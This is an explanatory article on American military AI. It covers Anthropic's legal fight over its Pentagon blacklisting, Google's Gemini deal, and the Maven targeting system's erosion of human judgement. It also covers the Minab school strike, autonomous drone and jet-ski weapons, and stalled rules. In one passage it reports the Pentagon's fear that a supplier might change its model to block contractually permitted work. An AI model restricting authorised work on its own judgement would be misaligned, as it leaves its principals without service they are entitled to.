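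Google's protesters wanted their company to take no part in war. Anthropic refused far less, and Claude was helping American forces plan strikes on Iran during the dispute. Anthropic had also entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, though it was not selected. Bateman observes that companies now try to rule out a much narrower range of military work. Refusing has become more expensive. Google gave up a contract, while Anthropic also lost business with other companies that work for the Pentagon.

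Amodei argues that language models are not ready to control fully autonomous weapons and need more testing. Anthropic's position on surveillance is stronger than it may first appear, because a promise to use Claude only lawfully would still allow a great deal of it. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that American agencies can legally buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance.

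The Pentagon replies that it does not conduct mass surveillance at home, already has a policy on autonomous weapons, and cannot work around a supplier's red lines. Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted a related argument, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work that the contract allowed, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. That concern is sensible for wartime software, but it is a better reason for the Pentagon to want another supplier than for Hegseth to blacklist Anthropic. President Trump's description of the company as "left-wing nut jobs" has made it harder to separate the security argument from politics.

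Finding another supplier was not easy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the Pentagon had depended on a single AI company and that putting a new model on classified systems took a lot of work. He said the Pentagon would "never again" rely on one model. The same reasoning against depending on one supplier applies to Palantir's platform.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and each side has won one case. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September the Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon keep removing Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear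 the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

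### Google comes back

Google removed its promise on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already done. The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google must remove safeguards in its models if they block a lawful use.

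Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 eventually signed, a quarter of the 2018 figure. This time Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A researcher who campaigned against the deal and then resigned writes in Transformer that employees with ethical objections won "zero binding concessions".

Laura Nolan thinks that layoffs have weakened technology workers and that the loss of the mailing lists has made it harder for Google's staff to organise. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many of the staff did not know about the contract. Google's managers also had more to fear from refusing than in 2018, because they had seen what happened to Anthropic. Some employees have since looked for other ways to put pressure on the company. DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise, and Lovely reports in *AI Worker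 Power is Near Its Peak* that they were not seeking higher pay.

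## Human control, the speed of strikes and autonomous weapons

A commander who uses the Maven Smart System still gives the final order to fire, but software now does much of the work that leads up to it. In 2023 and 2024 Manson spent time with people building the platform, who described targeting as a cycle with six points at which a person took part. She told Hendrix that, with Maven's help, computers were replacing the person at three of those points and the person was becoming a supervisor at one. If the supervised point is separate from the other three, people kept full control of only two.

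The count is only a rough guide to how much control people have lost, because some steps involve far more judgement than others. Copying coordinates from one program to another, for example, takes hardly any. But software that chooses which 50 of 1,000 possible targets an officer sees greatly influences what the military hits, even if the officer makes every later decision.

One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus quotes the line in his review. Approval can easily become routine, though the officer may have been right every time, and accepting a detection is not the same as ordering a strike. If the software is usually right, a person who checks each result carefully will nearly always agree with it. That person will probably start to check less carefully, and may then miss a serious mistake. Psychologists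 call this automation bias.

Manson wants the military to publish how long its people take to make each decision and how many sources they use to confirm each target. The share of the software's suggestions that officers reject would also be useful, though a very low share could mean either that the software is excellent or that the officers are inattentive. To find out which, the military could include known errors in an exercise and count how many the officers catch.

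### What Pentagon policy requires

Military leaders often say that there will always be a human in the loop, but Manson points out that this is not Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate". Manson told Bateman that the phrase is vague and implies supervision more than decision-making, and that the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic came down partly to the word "appropriate". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the Pentagon left the phrase unchanged when it revised the directive in 2023, and that American diplomats have relied on it heavily at the United Nations.

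Under this policy, a commander could exercise judgement by choosing an area and a time period, then sending in a weapon that finds its own targets there. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular flotilla. A weapon that searches for any ship of a certain type is autonomous, even if someone is watching and can stop it.

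The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

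The directive also excludes anything that is not a weapon system, so the disagreement over whether Maven is one matters in practice. General Chris Donahue, who as commander of the 18th Airborne Corps expanded its early support for Ukraine, later agreed wholeheartedly that Maven is a weapons system. A Navy officer quoted by Manson said soldiers should train as if it were one. Pollard finds that advice hard to dispute, but replies that it does not make Maven a weapon.

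Pollard is right in the ordinary sense, since Maven cannot fire anything. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention and rank them, which is close to what Maven does. If the Pentagon classed Maven this way, Maven would not need the senior review, but it would need realistic testing against an enemy trying to fool it and a display that trained operators readily understand. Maven ought to meet those two requirements however the Pentagon classes it.

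### Five thousand targets a day

The geospatial agency official who gave Manson the figure of 5,000 targets a day said the United States could once hit fewer than 100. Computer vision raised that to 1,000, the official said, and adding language models raised it to 5,000. This is a claim about capacity, and nobody has published a test that supports it. Hitting 5,000 targets would take thousands of bombs or missiles and the crews to launch them, so the figure probably describes how many targets the staff could prepare.

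At 5,000 targets a day, the military would have to deal with one every 17 seconds. If, for illustration, ten teams shared the work around the clock, each would have just under three minutes per target. At 1,000 targets a day they would have about 14 minutes, and at 100 a day nearly two and a half hours. To spend an hour on each of 5,000 targets a day, the military would need more than 200 teams.

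In three minutes, an analyst may be able to confirm that a box on the screen surrounds a rocket launcher, but can rarely find out whether a building is still used for the purpose listed in a database. Analysts can vet fixed targets weeks in advance, so they sometimes have more time than the day of the strike allows. Such short reviews are more worrying for targets that move or appear during the fighting.

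### The war in Iran

The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the first chance to compare these figures with a large campaign. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), American forces relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. Central Command has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

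The number of targets hit on the first day matched the official's figure for computer vision alone and was a fifth of the figure for language models. The pace then fell. According to Manson's interviews, the total reached about 6,000 after ten days and more than 12,000 by early April, which is roughly 550 a day for the rest of the first ten days and about 200 a day over the following month. These numbers do not support the official's claim, but they do not disprove it, because commanders may not have wanted to hit 5,000 targets in a day or had the missiles to do it.

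Boff argues in The Spectator Australia that the opening surge owed more to advance planning than to AI, and that the later pace was about the same as in Iraq in 2003. He thinks supplies and tired crews still limit a campaign more than computing power does. The falling numbers fit his explanation, because a military that has spent years listing fixed targets can hit many of them at once and then has to look for more. But staff can also use Maven to prepare the list, so the two explanations overlap. Separating them would require comparing how many people prepared the targets for each war and how long they took.

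Boff's larger objection is that Maven does not address why America loses wars. Its leaders, he writes, try to solve political problems by force, and more efficient force does not help. Manson similarly told Hendrix that the United States had not achieved its own stated aims in Iran despite the huge number of targets struck, and cited a remark by Jim Mattis, a former defence secretary, that "targetry is no substitute for strategy". They are right about strategy, but this is a stronger argument against the governments that choose the wars than against Maven, because better intelligence can still save soldiers and civilians in a war that should not have started.

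### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 123 children died, according to a later Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, Egypt Independent reports. The school stood next to a naval base, on land that had been part of the military compound.

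President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. By 11 March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, and people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error was probably the cause. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. People had begun speculating about AI's role almost immediately, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people.

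The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official said their release was delayed because the failures went back years and needed more examination. In early July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Lawmakers then demanded that the findings be published (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

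Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in the unreleased review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an article in a strongly anti-Trump newsletter. Builders had apparently walled the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite picture from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder also reports the missed note.

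By the time of the strike, the Pentagon had cut its civilian protection staff by about 90 per cent on Hegseth's orders. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian protection official reviewed the site. Staff used Maven to prepare and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some of them reportedly expected it to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no such warning about Minab.

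This evidence does not fully support the newsletter's headline. Nobody has shown that a Maven model chose the school or mistook it for a military building, and the faulty record was years old. The investigators reportedly listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, which is a criticism of how people used the software. Semafor's headline is also too simple, because misplaced trust in Maven may help explain why nobody caught the mistake. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it gave Maven a way to re-examine intelligence and flag errors that people had missed, though it might have done so even if Maven had not contributed to the mistake.

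The deaths in Minab seriously weaken the case for relying on human approval as the main safeguard. If the military followed its usual procedure, a person approved the strike, but that person could not correct an error they had not been told about. A simple comparison with other records might have helped more. Manson suggested on Fresh Air that software could check a target list against something like Google Maps.

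Bad records also caused such mistakes before AI. American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the CIA publicly admitted that it had labelled the map wrongly. Maven's supporters say the system makes war easier to audit because it tags each piece of data, which lets investigators trace what happened. That may help the Pentagon's investigators, but it cannot help the public while the report remains secret.

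### Fewer mistakes or more strikes

Cukor hoped that better information would stop American forces from killing civilians, allies and each other by accident. In Maven's early days he gave some suppliers a book about the rescue of Yazidi women whom ISIS had abducted, because he believed AI might have made an American rescue possible. This is the best moral case for Maven. Software can spot civilians whom analysts miss, and it can save time that people then spend on checking.

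But commanders can also use that time to strike more often, as Kraus notes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AI cuts the share of strikes that hit the wrong people from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, and that a commander orders 500 strikes instead of 100. Mistaken strikes would rise from four to ten. AI would then reduce deaths only if the extra strikes ended the war sooner or prevented something worse. In Iran the military sped up its vetting while the Pentagon cut the staff who protect civilians, which suggests that the saved time did not go into checking. But Hegseth chose to cut the staff, and another defence secretary could use the same software with more reviewers.

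Manson found a similar disagreement over Gaza, where Israel reportedly used AI targeting systems called Gospel and Lavender. Israel says it has obeyed the law of war. Several experts told Manson that policy, not AI, was to blame for the civilian deaths. Others argued that an army with a faster targeting system will use it more. Both groups could be right, because policy sets how many civilian deaths a commander will accept for a target, and AI affects how many targets the commander can apply that limit to.

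Pollard is more concerned about the decision to go to war. He argues that the prospect of American deaths makes presidents hesitate, so a technology that protects American troops may make leaders overconfident and less careful about starting wars. He calls this a moral hazard, the economic term for people taking more risks when someone else bears the consequences. The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to body armour and earlier drones, and hardly anyone would leave soldiers in more danger to keep presidents cautious. There is also no public evidence that confidence in Maven influenced the decision to attack Iran.

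The evidence on whether AI makes soldiers more detached is mixed. Several people with American military experience told Manson they suspect that fighting through screens and algorithms lessens the moral and mental toll of killing. Yet she notes that drone operators and analysts suffer from post-traumatic stress, so working at a screen does not protect everyone. Analysts might suffer less if software watched the video for them, but fewer people would then see what a strike had done.

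### Goalkeeper and Whiplash

Manson also reports on two secretive programmes for autonomous weapons. Goalkeeper is an aerial drone that launches from the side of a ship. Its developers first meant it to defend the ship and later adapted it to attack. Whiplash adds weapons and autonomous software to jet skis. China can build far more ships than the United States, but the United States makes many jet skis.

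The Office of Naval Research and others worked on the weapons for years, and the CIA took early versions to the region around Ukraine for trials. One jet ski washed up in Turkey, which worried Pentagon officials who wanted to keep the effort secret. Both programmes continue, though the Pentagon no longer uses their names in public.

The argument for autonomous weapons is about Taiwan. If China invaded and the United States decided to intervene, China would probably jam the links between American drones and their operators. A drone that needs a person's approval would be useless without that link, while an autonomous one could continue. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, wants large numbers of drones to hold off an invasion for about a month while other forces arrive and diplomats work. Some officials reassure allies that America will be ready but say privately that it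 isn't ready now.

Advocates also argue that mistakes would do less harm at sea, where a weapon that misses usually hits water. This assumes that civilian ships have had time to leave and that the weapons do not mistake American or allied vessels for Chinese ones. Under the directive, a drone that searched an area for any Chinese destroyer would count as autonomous, because a type of ship is not a specific group of targets. It would need the senior review unless the deputy secretary waived that requirement.

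The technology has often failed. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not worked well on these drones. Maven's team retrained its models on many pictures of Chinese ships, and in 2025 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was shown a video of them recognising Chinese destroyers. But sea spray on a lens could make a model lose track of a ship. The models also arrived late and were difficult to install on different companies' drones, and companies that preferred their own software resisted them.

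In one test, an autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while another boat was towing it. It capsized the towing boat, then turned towards the captain, who was in the water. The testers stopped testing and wrote new safety procedures.

In a passage of the book quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, Manson writes that America is "producing killer robots". In her interview with Bateman, she said that Goalkeeper and Whiplash "aren't quite there". Both statements can be true if the weapons can select and fire at a target but cannot yet do so reliably enough for war. The interview gives a better idea of how ready the weapons are.

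The Pentagon is nevertheless planning for many more such weapons. Its latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin work.

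### Attempts to write rules

Some members of Congress want firmer limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its approval does not make them law. Any rule also has to specify which weapons it covers, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

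Diplomats at the United Nations have had the same difficulty for more than a decade. The UN secretary-general has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wanted a ban by 2026. Manson describes the American position as build the technology first and decide what to regulate afterwards. She writes that American negotiators mainly wanted to protect their country's lead, while Chinese negotiators mainly wanted to slow the United States down.

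Manson was right to call the 2026 deadline "a lost hope". But on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

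If both timetables hold, the Pentagon's new command will begin work about a year before the experts finish. Manson expects the United States, China, Russia and Israel to stay out of any treaty, so it would not bind several of the countries most likely to use such weapons. A treaty limited to weapons that select their own targets would probably not cover the Maven Smart System, as long as a person approves each strike.
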